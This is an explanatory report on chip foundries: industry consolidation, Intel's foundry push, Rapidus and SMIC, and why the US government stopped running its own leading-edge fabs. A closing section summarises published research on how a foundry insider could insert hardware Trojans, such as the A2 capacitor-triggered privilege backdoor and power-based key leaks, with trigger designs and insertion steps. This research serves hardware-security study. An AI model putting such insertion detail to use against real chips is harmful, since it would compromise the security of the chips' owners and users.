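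If the owners of 20 designs shared a $30 million set of masks today, each would pay $1.5 million but get only a twentieth of the area of every wafer. Sharing suits a university or a company that wants a few prototypes. A product that sells in large numbers needs its own masks, because otherwise its owner would have to pay for 19 other designs on every wafer or find 19 partners who wanted just as many chips.

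### How design and manufacturing came apart

A service like MOSIS depends on design rules, which set limits such as how narrow a wire can be and how close together two wires can be. If a layout obeys the rules, the fab can make it without understanding the circuit, and the designer doesn't need to know the details of the process. Around 1980 the American engineers Carver Mead and Lynn Conway popularised a simplified set of rules that gave every dimension as a multiple of one basic length. People outside the chip companies could then learn to draw layouts that a fab would accept.

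The rules are far more complicated now but serve the same purpose, and the foundry gives them to designers in its process design kit.

The first fabless companies, such as the FPGA maker Xilinx, had to buy capacity from companies that also made their own chips. These suppliers could put their own products first when business was good, and might compete with their customers. TSMC opened in 1987 with backing from Taiwan's government, and its promise not to compete with customers removed that conflict. It describes itself as the pioneer of this "pure-play" foundry model.

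Established manufacturers gave up their fabs later. In October 2008 Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Intel's main rival in PC processors, announced that it would split off its factories. They became GlobalFoundries in 2009, with an Abu Dhabi state fund as the main investor. The deal needed approval from CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

AMD had spent $4.3 billion in cash on the graphics-chip company ATI two years earlier, so it needed the money as well as relief from the cost of future fabs. Forecasts from early in the decade had put the price of a new fab at up to $3 billion in 2003 and $6 billion by 2007. The split let AMD spend its money on design while someone else paid for the next factory.

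### From 27 manufacturers to three

WikiChip's *Technology Node* lists the companies that have had a cutting-edge fab for logic chips, the kind that process data, at each node. The number fell from 27 at 180 nm to 19 at 130 nm, 14 at 45 nm, ten at 32/28 nm and six at 22/20 nm. It was still six at 14 nm, but only Intel, Samsung and TSMC are listed at 10 nm. By 2019 IBM had sold its fabs and GlobalFoundries had stopped at 12 nm.

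There are still three manufacturers at 2 nm. Mujtaba reports in *Intel’s 18A-P Pulls in Apple’s Next M Chips* that Intel says it has reached high-volume production of its Panther Lake PC processor on 18A, its 2 nm-class node. WikiChip also lists the Chinese foundry SMIC at 7 nm, but that node is no longer the leading edge.

Some companies that left the list, such as Texas Instruments and Infineon, stopped pursuing the newest node but still make chips on older ones.

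### Why the leader tends to stay ahead

The cost of a fab explains why there is room for only a few leading-edge manufacturers, but not why one of them, TSMC, is so far ahead of the others. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, estimates that about 20 per cent of the market is open to TSMC's rivals (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026, *Analysis-Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*).

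TSMC's lead probably reinforces itself, partly because the more wafers a foundry makes on a new node, the more faults its engineers can find and fix. According to Fintool, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in early 2026 that the yield (the share of chips that work) of Intel's 18A node was improving by 7 to 8 per cent a month. If he meant that each month's yield was 7 to 8 per cent higher than the last, it would double in nine or ten months.

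The cost of each working chip depends on yield as well as the wafer price. If Rapidus charged $20,000 a wafer and TSMC charged the $30,000 that IBS forecast, Rapidus would be cheaper per working chip only with a yield above two-thirds of TSMC's, assuming both fit the same number of chips on a wafer. A foundry that is still improving its yield may therefore have to charge less per wafer and still cost customers more per working chip.

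High yields attract more customers, whose money pays for the next node. TSMC's spending on research and development rose by 21 per cent in 2025, but sales also rose quickly, so this spending stayed at roughly 7 per cent of revenue. A smaller competitor would have to spend a much larger share of its revenue to keep up.

EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* reports figures from the research firm IC Insights that fit this account. Between 2014 and 2019, TSMC's revenue per wafer rose by 13 per cent, while it fell by 2 per cent at GlobalFoundries, 14 per cent at UMC and 19 per cent at SMIC, none of which had moved to a node more advanced than 12/14 nm. But wafers on newer nodes also cost more to make, so higher revenue per wafer doesn't necessarily mean higher profit.

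Customers are also afraid to leave their foundry. An executive whose company uses TSMC told Okasaka and Nussey that the company could not switch everything to Rapidus, because "if it didn't work out, we couldn't go back to TSMC". A layout for one foundry's node doesn't work on another's, so a customer that tries a new supplier has to pay to redo much of the physical design and buy a second set of masks.

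### Intel finds an outside customer

Intel has long been the main exception to the split between designers and manufacturers, since it designs processors and makes most of them in its own fabs. It now wants to be a foundry as well. On 18 November 2026, Tan said that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A. Intel's technology chief, Pushkar Ranade, later said the customer would use 18A-P, an improved version that had entered small-batch trial production in June (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*).

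It is unclear in what sense this customer was the first, because the Japanese chip designer Socionext had said in August that it would develop chips on 18A-P. Intel did not explain how the new deal differed. In 2024, Intel said it expected an outside customer to submit a finished 18A design in the first half of 2025. Intel has not named the new customer or disclosed the size of the order. Tan also said 18A's yield had reached 70 per cent, but Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, notes that he did not say which measure of yield he meant.

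The order of events supports the idea that customers come to a foundry after its yields improve. When Tan joined Intel in early 2025, yields on 18A were low and unpredictable, and he was inclined to keep the node for Intel's own products. He changed his mind as yields improved and other companies showed interest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO recognizes its 18A node for external customers*. Intel could improve the process before it had outside customers because it had its own processors to make on it. A new foundry has no products of its own, so it has to persuade another company to be the first to use its process.

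The shortage of capacity at TSMC also helps its competitors. Minamikawa says that many customers can't get capacity there because their orders are small or TSMC gives them low priority. Samsung also has a $16.5 billion contract from Tesla, despite the yield problems that Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* describes. Some of this business might return to TSMC if AI demand weakened and freed capacity there.

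Intel's future as a foundry still depends on filling its fabs. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Intel might pause or abandon 14A, the node after 18A, if it could not secure enough committed demand. Intel has already misjudged its needs at least once. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that the company cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity.

Intel has also been TSMC's customer, even though it already had its own fabs. It used TSMC's 3 nm node for the main processor tile in Lunar Lake, its 2024 laptop chip, because TSMC had a better process at the time, not simply to avoid the price of a factory. Intel returned to its own process for the processor cores in Panther Lake.

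### Can a new company join?

Rapidus, which has $15 billion in state backing, is the clearest test of whether money alone can create a leading-edge manufacturer. At IBS's rate of $560,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, $15 billion would pay for a fab that makes about 27,000 wafers a month, slightly more than the 25,000 Rapidus plans. But building the fab would leave little of that money for research, and Rapidus also needs customers.

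In July 2026 Rapidus had about 60 potential customers but no committed volume customer, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). In October it announced partnerships with 17 companies that will help customers design chips. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital, told Okasaka and Nussey that this was "not yet evidence of commercial traction".

Rapidus's 2nm process is not ready either. The company has demonstrated working gate-all-around transistors, but it is reportedly struggling to combine them into working cells of SRAM, the on-chip memory that processors need (Shilov, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, 2026). Earlier in November, a spokesperson said that Rapidus was still working towards mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 and that its research details were confidential (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It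 Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026).

Terafab, Tesla and SpaceX's project in Texas, is taking a different approach. Its owners can use some of the chips themselves, and they plan to use Intel's 14A process, so they don't have to develop their own.

### How much does cost explain?

Xilinx was fabless in the 1980s, when fabs were far cheaper than they are now, so cost alone cannot explain why companies began to outsource. Specialisation was already attractive then, because a small team with a good design could start selling chips without learning to run a factory, as long as it could find someone to make them.

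The memory industry is another reason for doubt. Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix and Kioxia also use advanced processes, and they still design and make their own memory chips. A memory maker sells huge numbers of a few standard products, so it can fill a fab with its own designs. Logic chips come in thousands of designs, most of which sell in much smaller numbers. Whether a company can support its own fab depends on the fab's cost relative to how much the company can sell, and rising fab costs have left more and more logic companies with too few sales to justify one.

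Some companies could afford a fab but choose not to build one. Owning a factory would tie them to whatever process it could run, while a foundry's customer can choose a different node for each part of a product. AMD, which has not owned a fab since 2009, mixes nodes in its MI455X AI processor. According to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*, the processor has 320 billion transistors on 12 separate pieces of silicon, some made at 2 nm and others at 3 nm.

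## Why do governments not run their own leading-edge fabs?

Governments, like small chip companies, need too few chips to fill a modern fab. A government can run a half-empty fab with tax money, and the United States did so in the 1990s. As new equipment became more expensive, the government switched to buying secure capacity from IBM. IBM then left the business, and its successor stopped developing new nodes.

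### From main customer to minor one

In the early 1960s, a fab could serve almost the whole market for integrated circuits by supplying the US government. According to American Affairs, the Department of Defense and NASA were almost the only buyers in the first four years of production. The Air Force largely paid for Texas Instruments' first integrated circuit factory in 1961.

Personal computers and then mobile phones created a much larger civilian market. By the 1980s commercial chips were improving faster than military ones. The department ran Very High Speed Integrated Circuits, a ten-year research programme to develop better chips than any laboratory then had. Blessing finds that it led to no major advances, though it encouraged US chipmakers to invest in long-term research.

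### The NSA builds a fab

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, concluded in 1983 that it needed its own fab for classified chips. *Microelectronics Chip Manufacturing* (1995), the Department of Defense Inspector General's audit of the department's chip factories, says this was because the companies that could make good ASICs did not want to follow the NSA's security rules or meet its delivery schedules.

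Construction of the NSA's fab lasted from 1986 to 1990, and the building and its equipment cost about $125 million. Commercial fabs at the time cost between $175 million and $1 billion. Although the government owned the fab, the chipmaker National Semiconductor equipped it, supplied its manufacturing technology and ran it until January 1991, when the NSA took over.

The auditors found that the NSA was not using the fab fully. Its managers were buying unclassified chips from commercial suppliers and had not considered making them in-house. The auditors recommended that the agency look into doing so.

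By the late 1990s the NSA was seeking customers for its in-house chip fab. Rhea, in *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab*, describes a sales pitch by the agency's marketing director for microelectronics at a defence conference. The fab was starting about 1,000 wafers a month and had about 150 designs in production at once. Its customers included a Navy research centre and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which wanted radiation-resistant chips.

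The fab was also getting old. It made chips with features of 1,000 to 500 nm. The NSA planned to reach 220 nm by July 2000, but the leading companies were already at 180 nm by then. Michael Fritze of the Potomac Institute, a US think tank, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis In DoD's Trusted Foundry Program?* that the fab worked for a while but "became increasingly expensive to upgrade". The NSA eventually closed it, and the government lost direct control over the people, machines and files involved in making some of its most secret chips.

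### A cheaper fab that nobody bought

The Department of Defense had also tried to make small-scale production cheaper. In 1988 its research agency and the Air Force hired Texas Instruments to develop a flexible fab for small orders of ASICs. They expected each fab to cost about $30 million, roughly a sixth as much as the cheapest conventional fab. The programme's first phase cost $86 million.

The technology worked, but none of the three organisations considering such a fab bought one. An Air Force logistics centre in Sacramento asked for the money, but it had bought only about 200 ASICs in fiscal 1993, for $250,000, and the fab could have made 50,000 chips a year. If the centre had spread the fab's price over five years and kept using 200 chips a year, each chip would have cost $30,000 in capital alone, compared with the $1,250 it was paying.

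A second centre, in Utah, found that FPGAs met its needs at about $200 each. The NSA already had an underused fab.

The Air Force objected that the auditors were judging the programme by the wrong standard. It said the aim was to show industry how to make small batches cheaply, and that the department could benefit by buying from commercial fabs that used the new methods. The auditors agreed that the technology was a success but found no military need for more of it. The small fab would have cost about a thousandth as much as a 2 nm fab does now, so high costs alone can't explain why governments struggle to justify having their own fabs.

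### Renting a secure line from IBM

In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defence secretary, called for a strategy to ensure a supply of trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. The Defence Department and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry Program the following year. IBM won a ten-year contract as the only supplier of leading-edge chips, which it made at Essex Junction in Vermont and East Fishkill in New York.

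IBM could run military and commercial wafers on the same line. Its staff went through background checks, and it kept some steps of the military work separate from the rest of the fab. The government shared the cost of the machines with IBM's other customers, but it no longer owned the factory and depended on one company's willingness to stay in the business.

To find more suppliers, the department began in 2006 to accredit companies that offered older technologies, and later design houses, mask makers and packaging firms. (Accreditation mainly involves security clearances for staff and sites.) *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony to Congress on behalf of its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reports that there were 64 trusted suppliers by August 2014, but only IBM offered the leading-edge technology the department needed. Industry officials told the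 agency that defence contractors had made little use of the other suppliers.

The auditors generally counted anything at 90 nm or smaller as "leading-edge," although Intel was already selling 14 nm processors at the time.

Accreditation also gave companies little reason to invest. Blessing notes that the other trusted suppliers got no guaranteed yearly business, only the right to use their status when bidding for government contracts. In 2018 their most advanced process was still 90 nm.

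### IBM pays to leave

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, the company that had taken over AMD's fabs. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business. The government's contract was presumably worth little compared with the cost of keeping the fabs up to date, since IBM had to pay someone to take them.

The sale closed in July 2015, after the US committee that reviews foreign investments approved it. GlobalFoundries was based in the United States, but its main investor was Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The US government had lost an American-owned supplier for its most sensitive chips. It moved IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries' US arm, with an option to renew each year until 2023.

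The department could have foreseen the loss. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, warned that the department dealt with chip supply problems only as they arose. Mak told Congress that the department's strategy covered leaked secrets and malicious changes to chips, but not the risk of relying on one supplier. Her agency found no near-term alternative to IBM's fabs, and concluded that all the longer-term options it reviewed, including a government-owned fab, had risks and limitations.

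### GlobalFoundries stops at 12 nm

GlobalFoundries kept developing new nodes for three more years. In August 2018 it halted work on 7 nm, leaving 12 nm as its smallest node, because research costs were rising and only a few companies would need 7 nm chips. The department lost its route to newer nodes, although it had not changed its policy and nobody had refused to sell to it.

The department could buy chips made with GlobalFoundries' best process, 14 nm, from the company's newer fab in New York, but in 2018 that fab did not have full Trusted Foundry status. The former IBM fabs did, but their most advanced standard process was 32 nm. In 2019 GlobalFoundries agreed to sell the East Fishkill plant to the chipmaker ON Semiconductor.

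In September 2023 the department gave GlobalFoundries a new ten-year contract, worth up to $3.1 billion, for chips at 12 nm and larger. It also covers access to the company's design tools and libraries of circuit blocks. The contract secures a supply of chips that many weapons need, but leaves the department to find its leading-edge chips elsewhere. (It has since paid Intel to set up secure production of newer chips.)

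The contract could not keep GlobalFoundries at the leading edge, partly because it was too small. At the contract's maximum of $310 million a year, the department would need about 90 years to pay for IBS's $28 billion fab. TSMC's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 alone was five times the contract's ten-year maximum.

Fritze did not regard the 2018 decision as a crisis, because most military systems use chips that are at least a few generations old. Developing, integrating and testing a weapon takes years, and the military may then keep it for decades. He was more concerned about future needs, particularly hardware for AI. The Trusted Microelectronics Joint Working Group, part of a defence industry association, had been more worried a year earlier, when it warned that a lack of accredited fabs at advanced nodes could "precipitate a crisis" for the department.

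### Defence's share of demand

Fritze estimated in 2018 that military needs made up "maybe 1% or 2%" of demand at the big foundries. The research firm Databeans, cited in Semiconductor Engineering, put sales of chips for military and aerospace use at $2.9 billion in 2017. That was about 0.7 per cent of worldwide chip sales that year, which the Semiconductor Industry Association put at about $412 billion.

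The Databeans figure is the better guide, since Fritze was speaking loosely, but it covers chips of all kinds, including those from companies that run their own fabs, and it includes aerospace as well as defence. Either way, the share is around 1 per cent. It is probably lower at the leading edge, because the armed forces use so many older parts, and the AI boom has probably reduced it further since 2018.

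The government buys too few chips to have much influence over what foundries build. Orders for radiation-hardened chips, for instance, run to hundreds or thousands of units. Fritze said the government had "no leverage in terms of market share", and that many companies saw its business as an annoyance.

### What the chips would cost

If a government bought IBS's $28 billion 2 nm fab for its own use and needed 1,000 wafers a year, the fab would make 5,000 wafers over five years. Each wafer would cost $5.6 million in capital alone, compared with about $9,300 if the fab ran at full capacity. With about 500 working phone-sized processors on each wafer, that is about $11,000 a chip instead of $19.

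The 1,000 wafers are only an illustration, but past demand suggests that the order of magnitude is right. In the late 1990s, the NSA's fab started about 12,000 six-inch wafers a year, equal in area to about 3,000 modern 12-inch wafers. At 3,000 wafers a year, the capital cost of the 2 nm fab would still be $1.9 million a wafer.

Demand for custom chips may have been smaller still. The department's auditors estimated from a sample of contracts that the department bought fewer than 8,000 custom chips (ASICs) directly from chipmakers in fiscal 1993. Sixteen modern wafers would hold that many working chips the size of a phone processor. The estimate leaves out chips that arrived mounted on circuit boards, which buyers often didn't count.

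By the same formula, the NSA's fab looks quite economical, with a capital cost for the same area of silicon not very different from that of a full 2 nm fab, which is about $9,300 a wafer. At 12,000 wafers a year, the NSA fab's $125 million cost comes to about $2,100 a wafer, or $8,300 for the area of a modern one. Rhea puts the cost of the facility at over $200 million, which would raise the $8,300 to at least $13,300.

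Leading-edge fabs can no longer be as small as fabs once were. A fab needs at least one of every machine in the process, and a single standard EUV scanner costs about €232 million. Nobody could therefore build a fab for 1,000 wafers a year for $47 million, the price implied by IBS's rate of $560,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. Spread over 5,000 wafers, or five years of output, the scanner alone would add more than €46,000 to the cost of each.

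An $11,000 chip might be acceptable in a missile or a satellite. The total bill is harder to defend: $5.6 billion a year for five years, before materials, wages and research, to make chips that a foundry might sell for about $30 million a year. (That assumes IBS's forecast price of $30,000 a wafer.)

A government also tends to need many different chips, and each design needs its own set of masks. At the quoted price of $20–30 million for a 3 nm set, masks for the 150 designs in the NSA's fab would cost $3–4.5 billion, unless several designs shared a wafer.

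### Could a state pay anyway?

Trippel and colleagues wrote that the cost of a fab forces companies "and even nation states" to outsource. The table compares the $28 billion price with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates of military spending in 2024.

| Country | Military spending, 2024 | Price of one fab as a share | Yearly share if spread over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
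| United States | $997 billion | 3% | 0.6% |
| China | $314 billion | 9% | 1.8% |
| United Kingdom | $82 billion | 34% | 7% |
| France | $65 billion | 43% | 9% |
| Japan | $55 billion | 51% | 10% |
| Netherlands | $23 billion | 122% | 24% |

It is reasonable to say that the Netherlands cannot afford a leading-edge fab, but the United States and China could each buy one if they wanted it badly enough. In Britain, France or Japan, a fab funded from the military budget would take money from a large part of the armed forces, though any of them could pay for it from other budgets if it also served civilian industry.

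One fab would not keep a country at the leading edge for long, though. TSMC has recently brought a new node into volume production about every three years, and a state that wanted to keep up would need to equip a new fab just as often. At $28 billion per fab, this would cost about $9.3 billion a year, which is a little under 1 per cent of US military spending and 17 per cent of Japan's. The state could reuse some buildings and tools, but it would also have to pay for research.

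The U.S. government could instead build one fab and keep it running after newer nodes arrived, which would be enough for many weapons. But it would then own an expensive fab for older chips, which the Defense Department already gets from GlobalFoundries.

Money would not immediately buy the process knowledge either. The NSA relied on National Semiconductor for that knowledge, and any government starting today would need a similar partner. The three companies that make 2 nm-class chips in volume have little reason to help set up a competitor. A government could hire engineers and develop its own process, but its fab would make few wafers, so the engineers would have less chance to find and fix faults.

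A government fab in the United States would also depend on a foreign supplier for its lithography scanners, spare parts and repairs. According to Blessing, the Dutch company ASML became the only source for US lithography needs when it bought the American toolmaker Silicon Valley Group in 2001.

A government could reduce the cost by selling its fab's spare capacity. Other customers would help pay for the next node and give engineers more wafers to learn from. But a fab that sells most of its output is a commercial foundry and has to compete with TSMC. Governments that want their own leading-edge production now mostly back a commercial company instead of running a fab themselves.

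### Japan and Rapidus

Japan has spent heavily on Rapidus, a start-up founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido. In April 2026 the industry ministry approved another ¥631.5 billion ($3.96 billion) for research and development, bringing its R&D support to ¥2.354 trillion, according to Arab News' *Japan approves additional $4 bln for chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). The government has also bought ¥250 billion of shares, for a total of about ¥2.6 trillion, or $16 billion at the April exchange rate.

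The ministry plans to invest a further ¥400 billion in Rapidus shares by fiscal 2029, partly to help the company borrow from banks, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) also reports about ¥300 billion in planned subsidies for fiscal 2027. These plans would bring the total to about ¥3.3 trillion.

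James estimates that Rapidus needs about ¥5 trillion ($31 billion) for stable 2 nm production. At IBS's rate, a fab with Rapidus's planned capacity of 25,000 wafers a month would cost about $14 billion. If both estimates are right, more than half the money is for things other than the fab, such as developing the process and covering early losses. Rapidus is also supposed to move on to 1.4 nm chips, which will need further investment.

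Japan's government has tried not to run the chipmaker Rapidus. It normally limits itself to 11.5 per cent of the votes to avoid interfering with management, but it could take up to 60 per cent, enough to control the company, if Rapidus got into financial trouble, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt invests more in chipmaker Rapidus* (2026).

Japan is subsidising possible customers of Rapidus as well as the company itself. TrendForce (2026) reports that the industry ministry is offering up to ¥58.5 billion to Fujitsu and ¥17.5 billion to IBM Japan to develop AI chips. Both companies are expected to have the chips made at Rapidus. Making them may help Rapidus gain experience, but it wouldn't show that Rapidus can compete for customers who aren't subsidised.

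Rapidus has yet to make chips in volume, and trouble with SRAM has put it behind schedule. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that the company had planned to have working memory cells before the summer and was at least several months late (金融界, *日本2nm，悬了！*, 2026). On 3 December Nikkei Asia reported a delay to its most important products. Rapidus still plans to start making standard chips for cars and robots between October 2027 and March 2028, but it has postponed its faster chips for AI data centres until fiscal 2028 or later because their design kit is more complex (Faisal, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, 2026).

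This delay also affects the economics, because most customers want large volumes for AI data centres. A fab that opens with only standard chips may take longer to fill. The company hopes to make an operating profit around fiscal 2030 and sell shares to the public a year later. A government official told Okasaka and Nussey that nobody would know for ten years whether the project had succeeded, and that "no one will be able to take responsibility".

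### China and SMIC

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has received public money through several channels, so the total is harder to establish. In 2020 two state funds put $2.25 billion into its advanced fab in Shanghai. In 2024 China set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), but that money is for the whole industry. SMIC's capital spending was $7.3 billion in 2024, about a quarter of TSMC's.

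Unlike Rapidus, SMIC already sells large numbers of chips. In 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found a processor that SMIC had made at 7 nm. In December 2025 TechInsights found a newer Huawei processor made with an improved SMIC process, which fit transistors more densely than the 7 nm process but less densely than TSMC's 5 nm node. TSMC had been making 5 nm chips since 2020, so SMIC was still more than five years behind.

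SMIC's total capacity passed a million wafers a month in 2025, counted as 8-inch wafers, and about 96 per cent of it was in use in the third quarter. Most of this capacity is for older nodes. SMIC does not publish its output at 7 nm and below, so it is hard to tell how much leading-edge production China's money has bought.

Rapidus can buy EUV scanners and license a process from IBM, but it has no committed volume customer. SMIC has customers, partly because US export rules stopped Huawei from using TSMC in 2020, but the Dutch government does not let ASML sell EUV scanners to China. SMIC therefore has to print its finest layers in several passes on older machines. This takes more machine time and creates more chances for error, so each working chip probably costs more than it would with EUV.

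SMIC's progress shows that a large state can get well beyond the technology its rivals want it to have if it accepts high costs and has a protected market. Few other countries have a domestic market as big as China's. Neither company is a government fab like the NSA's, and neither depends mainly on military orders.

### What small government fabs do well

Old nodes suit governments much better than leading-edge ones. The machines are cheaper, the process changes little, and a fab can stay useful for decades because the weapons that use its chips stay in service that long. Commercial chipmakers often drop an old part when civilian customers stop buying it, though the armed forces may still need it for repairs.

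The NSA's fab was originally meant partly for this kind of work. It made obsolete parts that commercial firms could not or would not produce, and it could fill a special order in three weeks instead of the usual 12. Fewer than one in five of its large chips worked, according to Rhea, but that was comparable to the industry average at the time. An agency that needs only a few dozen chips can tolerate a low yield more easily than a company that must sell its chips at a competitive price.

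Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, has long made radiation-hardened chips in its own fab. According to the 1995 audit, Sandia supported the Trident missile programme, among others. Sandia says its service covers design, fabrication, packaging, testing and failure analysis, so a sensitive chip can go through every stage inside one organisation. Few commercial foundries would want such small orders, and a chip for a nuclear weapon doesn't need the densest transistors.

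Research laboratories also use small fabs for experiments. In the early 1990s, an Army laboratory in New Jersey made about 100 ASICs a year from gallium arsenide, a material used for some radio and radar chips. A Navy centre in San Diego could make about 1,500 wafers a year and worked with silicon on sapphire, which helps circuits withstand radiation. These quantities were far too small for a commercial fab, but they were enough to test new materials and make a few special parts.

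## What could a foundry do to a chip it makes?

A foundry that wanted to harm a customer could misuse the design, change the chips or withhold the order. The table sorts the main threats by the kind of trust they break. It uses the terms of Coleman's panel, in which "access" means supply.

| What the foundry does | What it breaks | Are the buyer's chips different? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the design or studies how it works | Confidentiality | No |
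| Makes extra chips and sells them | Confidentiality | No |
| Adds a circuit that leaks a secret key | Integrity and confidentiality | Yes |
| Adds a way to take control of the chip | Integrity | Yes |
| Makes the chip wear out early or shut down | Integrity and availability | Yes |
| Delivers late or not at all | Access | No chips arrive |

*A Tutorial on Design Obfuscation* (Pagliarini, 2021) lists four threats that researchers commonly study: hardware Trojans, piracy, overbuilding and reverse engineering. The list does not include a foundry's failure to deliver the chips.

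### Copies and extra chips

Overbuilding means making more chips than the contract allows and selling the surplus. The customer has already paid for the design and the masks, so an extra wafer costs the foundry only materials and machine time. The surplus chips are made with the same masks as the legitimate ones and work just as well. A foundry that also does the testing could report good chips as defective and sell them.

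Piracy is copying a design, or one circuit block within it, without authorisation. Reverse engineering is taking a chip or its design apart to learn from it. A competitor who buys a finished chip has to strip it down layer by layer, but the foundry can start from the layout.

### Chips that fail early or never arrive

A foundry could also make chips that wear out too soon. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier proposal to make transistors age faster by pushing the manufacturing process outside its normal tolerances. The damage would vary from chip to chip, much as ordinary manufacturing flaws do, and a buyer would have to destroy many chips to work out the cause. The earlier researchers explored the theory but did not make such a chip.

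A foundry that alters its manufacturing process to make chips fail cannot choose the day each one fails. The attack may also be hard to hide. Dorschel and colleagues note that attacks on the process often need noticeable departures from normal practice, or the help of more people.

Late delivery or refusal to deliver takes no technical skill. The buyer notices at once, but cannot quickly move the design to another foundry.

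### How a hardware Trojan works

A typical Trojan has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a circuit that detects some rare condition, and it keeps the payload inactive while the customer tests the chip. The payload does the damage. Researchers have demonstrated payloads that leak information, change the state of a processor or disable the chip.

Some Trojans have no trigger. According to Yang and colleagues, the first Trojan designed to be inserted during fabrication added about 100 gates to an encryption circuit and slowly leaked the key through the chip's power consumption. It ran all the time, which made it easier to detect, and the attacker needed physical access to the device.

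An elaborate trigger is less likely to go off by accident, but it needs more circuitry, which makes the Trojan easier to find by inspecting the chip or measuring its power use. Much of the research on Trojans is about designing small triggers that are unlikely to go off by accident.

Trippel and colleagues divide the work of adding a Trojan to a finished layout into three steps. The attacker must find empty space for the extra circuitry, find a security-critical wire with an exposed stretch to attach to, and connect the two. Space is usually available because the gaps between cells hold only filler with no logical function. Choosing the wire takes more understanding of the design because the layout has no labels.

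The attacker has to do all this without breaking the manufacturing rules, failing the customer's tests or delaying the order. If the attack succeeds, the customer usually cannot repair the chips. *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (2024) notes that hardware vulnerabilities found after fabrication generally cannot be patched.

### A2, a backdoor made of two cells

Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a Trojan called A2 into a simple open-source processor, the OR1200, and had the chip made at 65 nm. Like most processors, the OR1200 runs ordinary programs with limited rights and reserves full control for the operating system. A single stored bit records whether the running code has limited rights or full control. A2 changes that bit, which gives an ordinary program control of the whole machine.

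The trigger is a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, a little charge goes into the capacitor, and between switches the charge leaks away, so only rapid, repeated switching fills it. The researchers chose a signal that the processor raises when a program tries to divide by zero. Normal software hardly ever does this many times in a row, but an attacker can write a program that does. On the finished chips, the capacitor took 7 to 14 switches on average to fill, depending on the version of the trigger and the switching speed.

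A digital circuit could count the switches instead, but it would be much bigger. One that the researchers designed for comparison needed 91 cells and 382 square micrometres. The smaller version of A2's trigger measures about 6.4 by 2 micrometres, a thirtieth of that area. Yang and colleagues say the attack needs as little as one gate, while Trippel and colleagues count two cells, one for the capacitor and one for the logic gate that delivers the payload. A2 took up less than 0.08 per cent of a 2.1-square-millimetre chip.

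The researchers tested ten chips at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. The A2 attack worked on every chip at every temperature, and so did a second version that needed two signals to switch in alternation. Five ordinary benchmark programs, run at the same temperatures, never triggered either version. A2 delayed signals on the wire it was attached to by about 1.2 picoseconds, in a clock cycle of roughly 4,000 picoseconds. In simulation, its trigger used at most half a microwatt, while the processor used over 16,000 microwatts running the benchmarks.

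The experiment is convincing evidence that such a small circuit can work in real silicon, but weaker evidence that a foundry employee could have added it. In the threat model, the attacker has only the layout, cannot move existing components and doesn't know what tests the customer will run. But Yang and colleagues chose the processor and converted its code into gates themselves, so they knew what each wire did.

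"A2: Analog Malicious Hardware" argues that a foundry employee could work out what a chip's circuits do by extracting a netlist from the layout and simulating it. The paper reports finding the OR1200 processor's privilege bit in a netlist without meaningful names, by writing tests that made the bit change at particular moments. The OR1200 has a public specification, which makes this easier. A secret military chip would be harder to understand.

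To exploit A2, somebody also has to run the attacking program on the finished machine later. That is easy on a server where strangers can rent computing time, but much harder on a sealed guidance computer that runs one program.

### Leaking a key through the power supply

Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, looked more closely at how an insider would insert a trojan and how long it would take. Their attacker is one rogue employee at the foundry who knows chip design, has modern design software and can recognise an encryption circuit in a layout. The employee doesn't need to understand the rest of the chip, and cannot add pins or alter the clocks.

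Their test chip, also made at 65 nm, had four encryption circuits. Two used AES, the most common standard cipher, and two used PRESENT, a lighter cipher for small devices. The researchers first designed the chip as the victim would, then, acting as the attacker, added a Trojan to each circuit in the finished layout. They used a standard feature of commercial design software that lets engineers make late corrections without redoing the whole design.

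Each Trojan activates when its encryption circuit has finished a job and is idle. It then draws one of four levels of power, each representing two bits of the secret key. Anyone who can measure the chip's current precisely enough can read the key two bits at a time. The encryption still gives correct results, so testing the chip's outputs would not reveal the Trojan.

These Trojans were much larger than A2. In the design study that preceded the chip, adding them raised the share of the area filled with cells by 1 to 3 percentage points for the AES circuits and by 9 to 14 points for the smaller PRESENT circuits.

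The attack took 1 hour and 11 minutes of computer time: 17 minutes to extract the netlist, 48 to estimate the chip's speed and power, and only six to insert all four Trojans. That excludes the time needed to find the encryption circuit and the wires that carry the key, which Perez and Pagliarini say is hard to estimate because it depends on the attacker's skill. They expect AES to be easy to spot because its layout is so regular, and PRESENT to be harder.

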